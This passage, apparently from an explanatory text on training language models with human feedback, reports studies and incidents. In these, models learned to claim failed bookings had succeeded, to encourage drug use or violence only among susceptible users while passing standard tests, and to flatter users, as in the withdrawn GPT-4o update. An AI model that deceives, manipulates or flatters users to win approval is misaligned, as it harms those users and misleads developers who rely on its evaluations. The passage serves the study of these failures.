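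One remedy is to model what the evaluator could see and what she would have believed. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy every time, while a version that was given the evaluator's beliefs chose the right one three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which policy was right. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the machine was hiding errors, so designers cannot learn from the feedback how the evaluator would rate each case. They would also have to know what real evaluators believe, which varies from person to person.

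### Models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what trained models learn. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. The 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

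Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the booking tool failed with an error that the user could not see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted that encouragement. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

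At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some users susceptible, with backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. So few are enough because training rewards even a small gain in the average score. Suppose harmful encouragement gains 1 point with a susceptible user and loses 1 with anyone else. Giving it to everybody changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but giving it only to susceptible users raises the average by 0.02.

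Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed examples from safety training into the data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The model did look safer on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

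The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the users who rewarded manipulation, so the results do not show how many real people would reward it. They are still evidence that a fairly simple training method can find such people if they exist. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

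### Flattery in deployed chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed, but the episode fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation.

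*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured the effect of flattery on people. The 11 chatbots it tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In its experiments, participants who received flattering advice about personal conflicts became less willing to repair the relationship than those who received more critical advice. This may partly be because the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Yet the flattered participants rated the advice higher, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The experiments don't show which group would have been happier with its decision a year later. But a machine that took the ratings as evidence of good advice would learn to give more flattering advice, which discouraged reconciliation in these experiments.

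*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for similar effects in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Its criteria included whether the model supported unfounded beliefs, and whether it confidently told users what they should value instead of helping them work it out. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, though the rate was higher for personal subjects such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. The records show what people and the model wrote, but seldom whether anyone's values changed afterwards.

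For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for flattery and used the scores as a reward in training. In the company's early measurements, flattery in actual use was 69 per cent lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent lower for paying users. These figures cover only the flattery that OpenAI's measure detects. They may miss subtler kinds, just as the filter in the booking experiment stopped the obvious lies but left a subtler way to win approval.

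Developers could also ask for feedback later, when users know more. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will no longer give the booking assistant a thumbs-up. But waiting is less useful when the machine has changed the person's preferences. Bob would give a low rating before he became a conspiracy theorist, but a high one at any time afterwards.
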